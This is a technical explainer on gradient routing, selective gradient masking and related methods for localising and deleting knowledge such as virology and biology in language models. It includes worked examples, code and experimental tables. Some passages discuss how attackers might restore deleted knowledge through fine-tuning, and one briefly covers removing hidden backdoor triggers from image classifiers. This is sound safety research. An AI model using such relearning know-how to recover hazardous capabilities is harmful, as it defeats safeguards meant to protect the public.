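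The loss was lowest when about half of the tokens counted as language-specific. With this split, the reference router beat every fully learned router tested. Restricting all tokens by language gave the worst result, behind even an entirely free router. Assigning data to experts can therefore improve a model, as long as the developer leaves some of the data unassigned.

Falke and colleagues did not test removing experts, and the generic half would complicate it. The Thai experts may also process digits for the other languages, so deleting them could harm those languages too. It would also leave behind whatever the other experts learned from the names and numbers in Thai articles.

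The reference router is mainly meant to help grade learned routers. For each expert, Falke and colleagues found the language that supplied most of its language-specific tokens, then averaged that language's share over all experts. An expert whose tokens are 60% Thai and 40% Hindi scores 0.6 on this measure, which they call routing purity. Across 98 configurations, the trade-off between purity and even use of the experts depended mainly on how much text the load balancing covered at once, and it improved when balancing covered more sequences. A model with 9.6 billion parameters also reached a lower loss this way, with the largest gains on specialised text such as mathematics. This supports *RouterInterp*'s argument that balancing over small batches works against division by subject.

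Each task can in principle have its own expert. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a one-layer model and facts in fixed sentence patterns, such as "Paris is in France". In the paper's construction, attention separates the pattern from the subject, the router uses the pattern to select an expert, and the expert retrieves the answer. If a task has T patterns of at most L words each and fewer than N facts, its expert needs at most L·T + N neurons, however many other tasks the model handles. For example, with one six-word pattern and fewer than 100 facts, the expert needs at most 106 neurons.

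The proof sets the parameters by hand, so it doesn't show that training would find them. In experiments on synthetic facts, the match between tasks and experts was much clearer when the training objective explicitly rewarded routing by task than when training used standard objectives alone.

### Grouping examples by their gradients

In *Routing in Gradient Space*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) train the router to send examples to the same expert if their gradients would change that expert's parameters in similar directions. Their method, gradient-aligned routing, differs from gradient routing, which masks gradients according to labels.

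Let uₘ be the gradient from a small group of examples m, and pₘₖ the probability that the router sends the group to expert k. An extra term in the router's training rewards a high value of

A = Σₖ ‖Σₘ pₘₖuₘ‖² / Σₘ pₘₖ

The numerator is large when the gradients in an expert point the same way and small when they cancel out. The denominator is the expert's load.

Suppose three gradients each have length 1. The first two are nearly parallel, with an inner product of 0.9, and the third has an inner product of 0.2 with each of them. Putting the first two in one expert and the third in another gives a reward of (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9)/2 + 1 = 2.9. Pairing the third with either of the others gives 2.2, and putting all three in one expert gives 5.6/3, or about 1.9. Without the division by load, putting all three in one expert would give the highest reward, 5.6 compared with 4.8 for the first grouping,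 so the reward would encourage the collapse that developers try to prevent.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models on five mixtures, each containing five to eight text-classification tasks. In the tests that kept the original model frozen and trained eight small experts, gradient-aligned routing raised average accuracy to 77.0%, from 75.9% when training on the tasks alone. It also raised the share of an expert's gradient that came from its main task from 44% to 56%. Two standard load-balancing losses spread the work more evenly but left this share at 44%. Gradient-aligned routing added between 3% and 12% to training time in the cases they measured.

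The router never receives a task label, but labels still affect training indirectly because each group of examples comes from a single task. The developer doesn't know in advance which tasks an expert will handle, and two tasks with similar gradients may well share an expert. An expert that gets 44% of its gradient from other tasks is a poor candidate for deletion, and the main experiments did not try deleting any experts.

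### A quarter of a million small experts

A layer with 64 experts has to put many topics in each of them. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, avoid this crowding with 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many separate networks would take far too much memory, so they store 512 first halves and 512 second halves and combine them freely:

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ·σ(Uᵢx)

Uᵢ is the matrix of first half i, Vⱼ is the matrix of second half j, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The biases are left out here. The router scores the two sets of halves separately, then multiplies the scores to rate each of the 512 × 512 possible experts. One extra loss term encourages even use of the halves, and another encourages confident routing.

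Park and colleagues found that Monet averaged slightly lower across eight benchmarks than ordinary models of about the same total size trained on the same amount of text. At about 1.4 billion parameters, a variant of Monet that splits each expert lengthwise averaged 47.8%, compared with 48.4% for the ordinary model. At about 4 billion, the averages were 51.1% and 52.0%. The version in the formula scored slightly lower than the variant, with 46.3% at the smaller size and 50.3% at the larger.

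Nobody chooses what a Monet expert does, so people have to work out its role afterwards from the text that activates it. These roles can be very narrow, but a short label may still mislead. Park and colleagues label one expert "Chemical Compounds", and it responds to formulas such as SO₂ and CCl₄. But it also responds to the letters in "Formula F1" and "R3 and R4", which suggests it detects letters in many kinds of codes and formulas.

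Park and colleagues report that they could remove knowledge of particular domains and languages, and reduce toxic output, without degrading general performance. The other methods without assigned roles don't support as strong a claim about removal. But each half of an expert belongs to 512 experts, so erasing both halves of one expert would damage 1,022 others. A developer can stop the router from using an expert, but the parameters have to stay in the model, where someone with access to them could switch the expert back on.

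### Separate parts without separate tasks

Training can also separate the parts of a network by discouraging connections between them. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) describes ways to train small networks whose neurons fall into loosely connected groups, with little loss of accuracy. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (2025), Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues found that the groups in ordinary trained models are heavily entangled. They added a clusterability loss that penalises interactions between groups. In tests that included networks for recognising handwritten digits, the resulting circuits (the sets of components that carry out particular computations) were smaller and no longer overlapped.

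Smaller circuits are easier to study, but they don't let a developer remove a task by deleting one part. According to Roland and colleagues, Golechha and colleagues found no increase in task specialisation. This is unsurprising, because the clusterability loss depends on how the groups connect, not on what they do.

For example, a network might recognise digits with two unconnected groups of neurons, one for curves and one for straight lines, and add up their evidence at the output. This satisfies the loss because the groups don't interact. But recognising a 2 or a 5 takes both groups, and deleting the curve group would impair recognition of most digits without cleanly removing any one of them. A network with a separate group for each digit would satisfy the loss just as well, but no better.

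## How does gradient routing control where learning happens?

In gradient routing, every part of the network helps to process every example, but the developer's labels determine which parts learn from each one. Cloud and colleagues do this by multiplying gradients by chosen numbers during backpropagation, with different numbers for different examples. In a DEMix layer, by contrast, the expert that learns from a document is also the only one that processes it.

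### The routed derivative

Backpropagation treats a network as a graph. Each node is a number that the network stores or computes, such as a parameter or the output of a neuron, and an edge leads from each node to every node that uses it directly. To find how the loss depends on a node v, backpropagation takes each node u that uses v, multiplies the effect of u on the loss by the effect of v on u, and adds up the products. Cloud and colleagues insert one extra factor into each product:

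∂̃L/∂̃v = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ · (∂̃L/∂̃u) · (∂u/∂v)

The tildes mark routed derivatives, and the sum covers every node u that uses v. The calculation starts at the loss L, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and works backwards. The extra factor αᵥᵤ is the mask weight on the edge from v to u, and it can differ between training examples.

A weight of 1 on every edge gives ordinary backpropagation. A weight of 0 blocks the gradient along an edge, and a weight of 0.5 halves it. A negative weight reverses it, so training moves the parameters behind that edge in the direction that raises the loss. Weights can also exceed 1. When the monitor flags an attempt, Ward and colleagues double the gradients in the part they will later delete and block them in the other part. The doubling keeps the total training pressure about the same.

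Blocking one path can change the direction of a parameter's update as well as its size. Suppose a parameter v feeds two nodes, and the product of derivatives is 3 along the first path and −4 along the second. The ordinary derivative is the sum, −1, so training increases v. If a developer blocks only the second path, the routed derivative is 3, so training decreases v.

The routed derivatives then go to an ordinary optimiser, which turns them into parameter updates. A parameter with a routed derivative of zero may still move a little, because common optimisers carry over momentum from earlier examples, but this movement contains no information from the blocked example.

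Storing a separate weight for every edge and every example would take too much memory, so Cloud and colleagues mask the outputs of a few layers and use one mask for each class of data. For example, forget data (what the developer wants to be able to remove) gets one mask and retain data (what the model should keep) gets another. Masking adds negligible arithmetic compared with the network's matrix multiplications.

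### The same rule in code

Two lines of a program are enough to apply a mask to a layer:

```
act = layer(x)
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

The first line runs the layer on its input `x` and stores the output as `act`. In the second line, `mask` holds a weight for each number in `act`. The term `act.detach()` has the same values as `act`, but backpropagation treats it as a constant, so no gradient passes through it.

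The two terms add up to the original output, because mask·act + (1 − mask)·act = act. The gradient can flow back only through the first term, so the program multiplies it by the mask. Suppose the layer outputs 5, the mask is 0.25, and the gradient arriving from the next layer is 8. The next layer receives 1.25 + 3.75 = 5, and a gradient of 0.25 × 8 = 2 continues backwards. With a mask of −0.75, the next layer receives −3.75 + 8.75 = 5, and the gradient that continues backwards is −0.75 × 8 = −6.

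### Every part still contributes to the prediction

Routing leaves the forward pass unchanged, so a submodule that can't learn from an example still helps to process it. DEMix experts, by contrast, can't build on one another's features. After training, a routed network also doesn't need a label or estimate of a new text's domain.

The unchanged forward pass also limits what routing can guarantee. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two parts, one to keep and one to delete, and the target for a forget example is 3. The part to keep already contributes 1 from training on retain data. Routing lets the forget example update only the part to delete, so that part learns to contribute the remaining 2. After deletion, the network still outputs 1. Routing controls which parameters an example updates, but some of the ability meant for deletion may come from parameters that other examples trained.

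The same property makes absorption possible, because the part that will be deleted is running when the network processes an unlabelled forget example. In DEMix, a feature in one expert doesn't stop another expert from learning it, because the two never run together.

Gradient routing is also simpler to set up than interchange intervention training, because it requires only a rule for which data may update which part of the network, not a causal graph. Interchange intervention training takes several forward and backward passes per example, which gradient routing avoids.

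### Masking activations or parameters

A developer can mask the gradient at an activation (a number that the network computes during the forward pass) or at a parameter. The effects differ, as a network with two weights shows. Let a = ux and y = va, with x = u = v = 1. The target is 3 and the loss is ½(y − 3)². The output is 1, so the error y − 3 is −2, and ordinary backpropagation gives

∂L/∂v = (y − 3)·a = −2

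∂L/∂u = (y − 3)·v·x = −2

Suppose this is a forget example and the developer wants neither weight to learn from it. The table shows the gradients under each kind of mask and the output after one update with a step size of 0.1.

| Mask | Gradient for u | Gradient for v | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −2 | 1.44 |
| Gradient blocked at the activation a | 0 | −2 | 1.20 |
| Gradients of both parameters set to zero | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

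Blocking the gradient at *a* stops *u* from learning, because the error has to pass back through *a* to reach *u*. But *v* comes after *a*, and its gradient uses the value of *a* from the forward pass, which the mask doesn't affect. So *v* keeps learning and the output moves towards the target.

Masking the activation can also stop earlier weights from learning when they should. Suppose x = ts, where t is an earlier weight and t = s = 1, and the developer wants t to learn from this example. The ordinary gradient for t is (y − 3)·v·u·s = −2. Masking the activation a reduces this to zero, while masking the parameters u and v leaves it at −2.

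Both problems occur in language models. A feedforward layer uses one matrix to compute its hidden neurons and a second, the down-projection, to combine their outputs. Masking the gradient at a hidden neuron protects its weights in the first matrix but not in the second. Training on virology text could therefore still change how the model uses the neurons it is supposed to keep. The matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads has the same weakness.

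For these reasons, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues mask parameter gradients instead in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). Their variant, selective gradient masking (SGTM), computes every gradient as usual. If the example has a forget label, SGTM then sets the gradients of all parameters outside the designated part to zero before the optimiser uses them. The error still travels back through the protected parameters, so it reaches designated parameters in earlier layers undistorted. The general formula covers this case too, because an edge that leaves a parameter affects only that parameter's gradient.

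SGTM also masks every layer, whereas the original method from Cloud and colleagues left some layers free to learn from all the data. Unlike the original method, it sets the designated parameters to zero in the forward pass on examples confidently labelled as retain data, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.

Shilov and colleagues compared the variants by trying to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. With the original activation masks, the model's final losses on biology and other subjects were close to those of a model trained on filtered data and stopped a fifth of the way through. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking activations, since the methods also differ in which layers they mask. It also used a designated part of the same size for both methods, which may not suit the original.

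A further variant of SGTM tests the down-projections more directly by letting forget data update them and the corresponding attention matrices, while masking everything else. This variant performed slightly better on the material to keep, but removed less biology for a given level of that performance. The leak through these matrices therefore seems to matter in practice.

Activation masks make it easy to route one token and leave its neighbours alone, because each token has its own activations. Programs normally sum a parameter's gradient over a whole batch, so the simplest way to mask that gradient is to give each batch a single label.

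### Splitting a code for handwritten digits

Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated gradient routing on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The inputs were images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. An encoder turned each 28 × 28 pixel image into 32 numbers, and a decoder turned those numbers back into an image. They wanted the first 16 numbers to describe only the digits 0–4 and the last 16 to describe only the digits 5–9.

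The mask applies to the gradient at the encoder's output. The decoder receives all 32 numbers and learns from its error as usual, but the gradient enters the encoder only through the first 16 numbers when the image is a 3, and only through the last 16 when the image is a 7.

To check the split, they trained separate decoders, called certificates, to rebuild all ten digits from one half of the code. The certificates' gradients never reach the encoder, so training them doesn't change the code. If the main decoder can rebuild a 3 from the whole code but a certificate can't rebuild it from the last 16 numbers, those numbers hold little usable information about it, though a more powerful certificate might still find some.

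The certificate for the last 16 numbers had an average error per pixel of 0.08 on the digits 5–9 and 0.32 on 0–4, for which it produced nearly the same image each time. The main decoder could rebuild all ten digits.

This result depends on an L1 penalty, a term in the loss equal to 0.003 times the sum of the absolute values in the code. Routing alone doesn't stop the last 16 numbers from responding to a 3, because the strokes that an encoder learns to detect in the digits 5–9 also occur in the digits 0–4. The penalty suppresses this response because Cloud and colleagues route only the gradient of the reconstruction error. When the image is a 3, the penalty pushes all 32 numbers towards zero, but the reconstruction error can counteract this only in the first 16.

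Cloud and colleagues also trained versions without some of these ingredients. The table gives the certificate's errors for the last 16 numbers. The runs in the first and third rows used a second penalty, which discourages correlation between the halves, but the split still occurred without it.

| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing without penalties, a separate decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
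| Penalties without routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| L1 penalty without routing, trained on 5–9 only | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Routing of 5–9 only, stronger L1 penalty on the last 16 numbers | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Neither routing nor the penalties alone produced a split. With routing, no penalties and a single shared decoder, the certificate failed on both groups of digits, with an error of 0.32 on each. The last 16 numbers therefore no longer usefully described even their own digits.

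The fifth row shows that a penalty and a restricted training set can produce much of the same structure without routing. A developer could train one autoencoder on each group of digits and join the codes. The last row is more distinctive because a weaker split still appeared when the digits 0–4 could update both halves of the code. In that run, the penalty on the last 16 numbers was almost seven times as strong, so the encoder could incur a smaller penalty by describing these digits in the first half.

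Cloud and colleagues got similar numbers with most other groupings of the digits, and also split the code into ten parts, one per digit. But the visible difference between the groups was smaller with other settings. They describe the separation as unnatural for this task, which is why it needs such a heavy penalty. They also tried the method on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, assigning 50 classes to each half of an image classifier's features. The features separated, but accuracy fell significantly. Brief checks suggested that routing caused the fall, not the penalty.

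### Routing one word to one number

The second demonstration used a language model with 303 million parameters and 20 layers, trained on educational web pages. In such a model, a list of numbers called the residual stream passes from layer to layer at each position in the text, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. The individual numbers, or dimensions, usually have no recognisable meaning, but Cloud and colleagues tried to give one of them a meaning chosen in advance.

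One experiment routed a single token, the word "California" with a space before it. Wherever it was the next token in the training text, the gradient was blocked at the outputs of layers 6 to 18 in every dimension except the first. The error in predicting "California" could then pass back through those layers only through the first dimension, so it mainly trained the weights that write to that dimension. All other tokens still trained every dimension, so the first was not reserved for the routed data, unlike the two halves of the digit code.

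To choose the next token, the model compares the final residual stream with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. After training, the vector for "California" with a leading space aligned best with the first dimension, followed by "California" without the space, the fragment "Californ", and then Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Arizona. Cloud and colleagues had routed only the first of these tokens. A dimension that already helped to predict California was probably useful for predicting other states too, and nothing prevented the model from using it for them. Cloud and colleagues count this as an early sign of absorption.

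The 300 best-aligned tokens include "Sacramento", "Fresno" and "Schwarzenegger", but also "timeout", "villain" and "parsed". The list ranks the tokens but does not give the strength of each match, so it is hard to tell where the real association ends.

Changing this one number also changed what the model wrote. Steering methods usually add a vector with a value for every dimension of the residual stream. Cloud and colleagues instead subtracted 30 from the first dimension after layer 10 (California happened to lie in the negative direction). They printed five short texts with this change and five without. Four of the five steered texts mention California (the fifth is about the nervous system), and none of the unsteered ones do. The steered writing is often confused. For example, one text ranks California's wine industry third among Florida's industries. Some of the unsteered writing is confused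 too.

Five texts are too few to measure how reliable the steering is, but the experiment shows that a developer can choose in advance where a concept will have an influence. The model may also represent California outside the first dimension, since Cloud and colleagues did not report deleting that dimension to test this.

### Choosing the data, the region and the weights

The developer has to choose which data to route, where in the network to route them, and how strongly to mask the rest. Cloud and colleagues compare choosing masks to choosing a network's architecture. Developers use intuition to pick some candidates, then run small experiments to find which work.

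The simplest way to choose data is by token, ignoring context. Cloud and colleagues did this to remove stories about trees and forests, the "forget" stories, from a model of children's stories. They set each token's mask according to how much more often it appeared in the forget stories than in the others. The token "tree" appeared about 100 times per 10,000 tokens in the forget stories and never in the others, so it received the full mask, a weight of −0.75 on the model's original neurons. The rates for "bird" were 73 and 19, so its mask blended 58.5% ordinary training with 41.5% full masking, giving a weight of 0.585 × 1 + 0.415 × (−0.75), or about 0.27. Words such as "the" trained every neuron normally.

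These masks are part of a method called Expand, Route, Ablate, which adds new neurons to a model, routes forget data to them and deletes them after training. When Cloud and colleagues used it for virology in a larger model, they routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", and set the weight on the original neurons to −0.00000005. That is effectively zero, whereas −0.75 pushes the original neurons strongly in the opposite direction to normal learning. The two applications therefore needed very different weights, and no general rule connects them.

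Negative weights also do more than determine where learning happens, because they train the original neurons to predict the token worse. Cloud and colleagues suspected that the new neurons were raising a token's probability while the original ones lowered it, and worried that this opposition, rather than localisation, might explain the damage after deletion. Preliminary measurements suggested otherwise, because the damage extended to tokens in the forget stories that they had not routed. They still describe the learning dynamics as an open question.

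The region has to be large enough to learn what the developer routes to it. It should also be a plausible place for the knowledge, and deleting the region should do the network little harm. Cloud and colleagues used feedforward neurons, partly because earlier research had found factual knowledge there. When they routed to attention heads, deleting the heads did too much damage to the abilities they wanted to keep.

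Strict masks and a small region can prevent the full model from learning the routed subject properly. Shilov and colleagues set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feedforward neurons in each layer for biology. Before they deleted this region, their model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. In another configuration, they set aside 256 neurons and let biology text also update the down-projections and the token embeddings. This reduced the shortfall to 30%, but deleting the region then removed less of the model's biology ability. Afterwards, the model was as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 88% less compute, compared with 99% less under the strict masks. Both the region and the masks changed, so it's unclear from this comparison which mattered more.

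Cloud and colleagues found the results sensitive to all of these choices, which made it hard to remove one ability while keeping the others. In a post about the work, they say the language-model experiments needed careful tuning of the tokens, the size of the region, the learning rates and the penalties, and that performance on retain data still dropped noticeably. This much tuning might be too expensive for large models. They also suspect that a simple method of routing many concepts to separate regions would raise the training loss. *Selective modularity* therefore prioritises finding routing methods that keep performance competitive.

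Later designs may be easier to tune. Roland and colleagues replace the fractional weight with a probability. When a batch belongs to one module, that module always learns from it, but the shared core does so only some of the time. On average, a probability of 0.1 has the same effect on the core's gradient as a weight of 0.1, and lower probabilities isolate the module more strictly.

A second probability sets how often a randomly chosen module also runs on general text, so that the core learns to work with different combinations of modules. Across the range of settings that Roland and colleagues tested on children's stories, the compute ratio (1 means as good as an ordinary model) fell from 1.05 to 0.92 on the topics they wanted to keep and from 0.77 to 0.71 on those they wanted to remove. Performance changed gradually with this setting, although the models were small and the text was simple.

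## Does deleting a module remove what it learned?

Deleting a module can remove most of what a model learned from the routed data. In the strongest experiment so far, the model needed about as much text to relearn the deleted subject as models that had never trained on articles about it needed to learn it. However, the model was small, and the evidence consists of loss measurements. Loss can rise for reasons other than missing knowledge, so a single loss measurement after a deletion is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

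### What each test rules out

The simplest test measures the loss on forget data and retain data before and after the deletion. If the loss on forget data hardly changes, the model kept the ability. If both losses rise by the same amount, the deletion probably damaged the whole network. The developer hopes the loss will rise more on forget data than on retain data, but this result can have several causes.

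One possibility is that the network now gives a few words extremely low probabilities. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. Suppose 5% of the tokens in a text are the word "virus", the damaged network always gives it a probability of one in a billion, and the loss on the other tokens averages 3. The overall average is then 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 20.7, or about 3.9. Raising the probability of "virus" to one in a thousand everywhere would cut the average to about 3.2 without teaching the network any virology.

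Shilov and colleagues make this kind of correction before they compare models. They add a constant to the network's score for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and train the constants to minimise

L_forget + 100·L_retain

The constants are the same in every context, so they can correct how often the model predicts "virus" but can't teach it which contexts to predict the word in. The weight of 100 prevents the correction from lowering the forget loss by making predictions on everything else worse. Every model gets the correction, including those trained on filtered data, to keep the comparison fair.

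An average loss can also hide large differences between tokens. Ten tokens with a loss of 4 each have the same average as nine tokens with a loss of 3 each and one with a loss of 13. Plotting the loss for each token shows whether the model got worse at the subject generally or only at a handful of words.

Knowledge might also remain in the parameters even if the model's outputs no longer use it. The relearning test checks for this by fine-tuning the model on forget data. If the deletion only disconnected the knowledge, a little fine-tuning should restore it. Any capable model can learn virology from virology texts, so recovery alone doesn't show that the deletion failed. Relearning speed should instead be compared with that of a model that never trained on the forget data. If both models take equally long, the deletion left little that speeds up relearning.

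### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues wanted to remove what a 28-million-parameter model learned from children's stories about trees and forests, which made up a fifth of all the stories. They added 64 neurons to each of the model's first five layers, routed the training on those stories to the new neurons, and deleted these neurons after training. They then repaired the model by fine-tuning it on 64 other stories, usually for no more than two steps.

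They also trained a control model with the same extra neurons but no routing. Deleting those neurons had almost no effect, so the damage in the main experiment came from routing and not from the loss of 320 neurons.

The models' stories suggest that this damage went beyond knowledge of trees. A model trained on filtered data had not learned what an oak was, but it continued an opening about a big oak tree with a mostly grammatical story in which the oak is called Bob and goes to a store for thread. The routed model continued the same opening with "So one day it got a yummy" and became less coherent from there. Its high loss on forget stories therefore partly reflects a weaker ability to form sentences.

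Given an opening about a girl named Lily, the routed model wrote fairly well but left out words. In one story, the characters find a toy "under a big, and the boy was very happy", where the missing word is presumably "tree". The model may have omitted it because the negative mask weights had trained the original neurons against that word. Cloud and colleagues printed only two samples per opening, so these are only illustrations.

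When every story to be forgotten was labelled, data filtering resisted relearning best. Expand, Route, Ablate did about as well as representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), once Cloud and colleagues corrected for its poorer general performance. RMU fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal representations of the data to be forgotten.

### The virology experiment

In the larger test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters on about 13 billion tokens of educational web pages, plus a collection of virology texts to make sure the training data covered virology. They routed 20 virology tokens to 80 feedforward neurons in each of the first eight layers, and set those neurons to zero after training.

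They then repaired the model with 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text. For the relearning test, they trained it for 20 more steps on two virology texts and recorded the lowest loss it reached on other virology texts. The table gives the losses, with the change from the original model in brackets.

| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
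| Virology, leaving out the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

Immediately after the deletion, the loss rose more on general text than on virology, so the model was badly damaged but had not selectively lost virology. After the repair, the loss on general text returned almost to its original level, but the loss on virology did not. The remaining increases in loss are equivalent to a 17% drop in the probability of the correct token for virology and a 3% drop for general text.

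When the 20 routed tokens are left out (second row), the increase falls only from 0.182 to 0.171. It would have nearly vanished if the deletion had only made those tokens improbable. Routing a few words therefore also affected how the model handles the surrounding subject.

This is a mild relearning test, though. The repair used 4,096 passages of general text, while the relearning used two virology texts repeatedly. Performance on general text therefore had a much better chance to recover, which may explain part of the gap between 0.182 and 0.032. Cloud and colleagues also didn't compare the result with a model that had never seen the virology collection. The experiment is decent evidence that routing concentrated some virology knowledge in the chosen neurons, but it doesn't show that an attacker with more text would struggle to restore it.

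### Why the rest of the network suffers

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) studied the related problem of language models memorising passages repeated in their training data. They first tried a form of gradient routing in which repeated stories could update only one group of feedforward neurons, the memorisation neurons, and all other stories could update only the remaining neurons.

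This model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model even before any deletion. A repeated story still teaches ordinary English, but most of the neurons could no longer learn from it. Deleting the memorisation neurons made the predictions even worse, and the added damage was greater the longer the model had trained.

The extra damage arises because neurons adapt to one another even when they learn from different examples. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two parts, one to keep and one to delete, and the target for a retain example is 2. If the part to delete contributes 0.5 on this example, the part to keep learns to contribute only 1.5. Deleting the other part then leaves an output of 1.5 instead of 2, an error on an example unrelated to the forget data. For a simplified two-layer network, Ghosal and colleagues prove that deletion doesn't recover the network that training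 without the memorised example would have produced.

For the same reason, routing does not meet the strictest standard of removal, exact unlearning. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026), a paper on retrieval models, defines this as a procedure whose final model depends only on the starting parameters, the retain data and the random choices made in training. Replacing the forget data with any other data of the same size would then leave the distribution of possible final models unchanged. Blocking the gradient from forget data doesn't guarantee this, because the data can influence the kept parameters in other ways. In the example above, the forget data changes the part to be deleted, and that part's output then changes what the other part learns from retain data.

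In Ghosal and colleagues' own method, every story updates a shared 70% of the feedforward neurons in each layer. The remaining 30% are "sinks". Each story's identifier switches on its own fixed selection of sinks, and the others stay off. The shared neurons keep general patterns because these recur across stories. Details of a single story tend to fade from the shared neurons as other stories overwrite them, but last longer in sinks that few other stories use. Because each sink is usually off, the rest of the network also learns not to depend on it.

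Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. With the sinks removed, the models predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models did, and the gap between their loss on memorised stories and their loss on new ones shrank by at least half. A substantial amount of memorisation remained, and they do not establish whether someone deliberately trying to extract the text would succeed.

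### Three kinds of data in selective gradient masking

SGTM reduces the same dependence by switching off the designated parameters on retain data. It divides the data into three sets by how confident the developer is about each example.

| Data | Designated parameters while processing | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently forget | On | Designated only |
| Confidently retain | Off | All others |
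| Unlabelled | On | All |

In the example with a target of 2, if the designated parameters were off during training, the part of the network being kept would learn to contribute the full 2, so deleting those parameters would not hurt performance.

Hiding the designated parameters on all the other data would prevent this dependence more thoroughly, but it would also prevent absorption, which is the reason to prefer routing to filtering. The unlabelled set allows absorption but lets the two parts adapt to each other on some of the data.

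### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues trained their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models on 3.7 billion tokens. They used Wikipedia's classifier to label each article by topic. Biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, were the forget data. They assigned a random 10% of the other articles to the retain set and left the rest unlabelled. The topic labels have natural errors, because an article on medicine can contain a lot of biology.

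The experiment compared SGTM with two data filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict filter also removed those on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those given filtered data trained on more of the remaining text. The table converts each model's final loss into the compute an ordinary model, trained on unfiltered data, would need to reach the same loss. The last row shows the results of the relearning test.

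| Measure | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% less | 96% less | 99% less |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% less | 67% less | 38% less |
| General knowledge | 10% more | 15% more | 5% less |
| Fine-tuning steps to recover biology | 325 | 350 | 350 |

SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. The biology figures look closer than they are, since 1% of the compute is a fifth of 5%. However, SGTM's 99% is the least certain number in the table, because it lies just outside the range of the models used to calculate it. Shilov and colleagues converted losses into compute by fitting curves to four ordinary models, the smallest of which used about 1.8% as much compute as the largest.

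The paper inconsistently gives SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 5% in some places and 6% in others, though both figures refer to the measure in the table. This measure reflects how much less the model learned, not how much longer training took. The penalty is larger relative to the weak filter, whose model did as well on general knowledge as an ordinary one trained with 10% more compute. SGTM therefore got about 14% less out of the same compute budget than the weak filter did.

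The token-by-token losses support the claim that the model's knowledge of biology is gone. SGTM shifted the whole distribution towards moderately higher losses, without producing a small group of extreme ones. Shilov and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with articles on the military and warfare as the forget data.

The relearning test consisted of fine-tuning all of a model's parameters on an equal mix of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of the unfiltered model. A model treated with RMU reached that loss in 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens. The SGTM model needed 350 steps and 92 million biology tokens, about two-thirds as much biology as the whole training set contained. RMU had evidently left most of the knowledge in place, whereas the SGTM model had to relearn much of the subject.

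### Could the model just be worse at everything?

A poorly trained model would also have a high loss on biology, and it might relearn slowly because it learns everything slowly. The SGTM model was slightly worse on general knowledge than either filtered model, so the comparison needs a control for this.

Shilov and colleagues compared the models throughout training, not only at the end. At any given loss on general knowledge, SGTM had a higher loss on biology than both filtering methods. The same was true at any given loss on the neighbouring subjects. SGTM's higher loss on biology therefore can't be explained by the model being weaker in general.

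The relearning test used earlier versions of the filtered models, the weak-filter model after 8,500 of its 9,689 training steps and the strict-filter model after 8,000. At those points, each was slightly worse on general knowledge than the finished SGTM model. All the models were then fine-tuned on biology again.

This time, SGTM recovered in about the same number of steps as the weak-filter model. Its lead over the strict-filter model lasted for roughly the first 100 steps. Even after allowing for its general weakness, SGTM resists relearning about as well as a model that never saw the labelled biology articles. But its small advantage over weak filtering in the table (350 steps to 325) disappears in this control, so that advantage may have come from its general weakness.

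The control also shows that SGTM started with a higher loss on biology than the weak-filter model, but that its loss fell faster at first, until the two losses were equal. Shilov and colleagues infer that fine-tuning can easily restore some of the deleted knowledge, but that most of it takes much longer. A developer who compared the methods by their loss immediately after deletion would therefore overestimate SGTM's advantage over filtering.

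### Moving unwanted learning in a finished model

SGTM has to start at the beginning of training, so it can't help a developer who discovers a problem later. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to image classifiers already trained on corrupted data, such as mislabelled pictures or pictures with a hidden mark that triggers a wrong answer.

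The method adds new neurons to the trained network, then uses the known corrupted examples to make the original neurons unlearn the corruption. This also damages the network's normal performance, so the method fine-tunes it on the full training set. That set still contains corrupted examples that nobody has found, which would otherwise teach the original neurons the same errors again. To prevent this, all the known corrupted examples pass through the same selection of new neurons during fine-tuning, while every other example gets a random selection. The neurons in the shared selection learn the corruption, and deleting the new neurons removes it.

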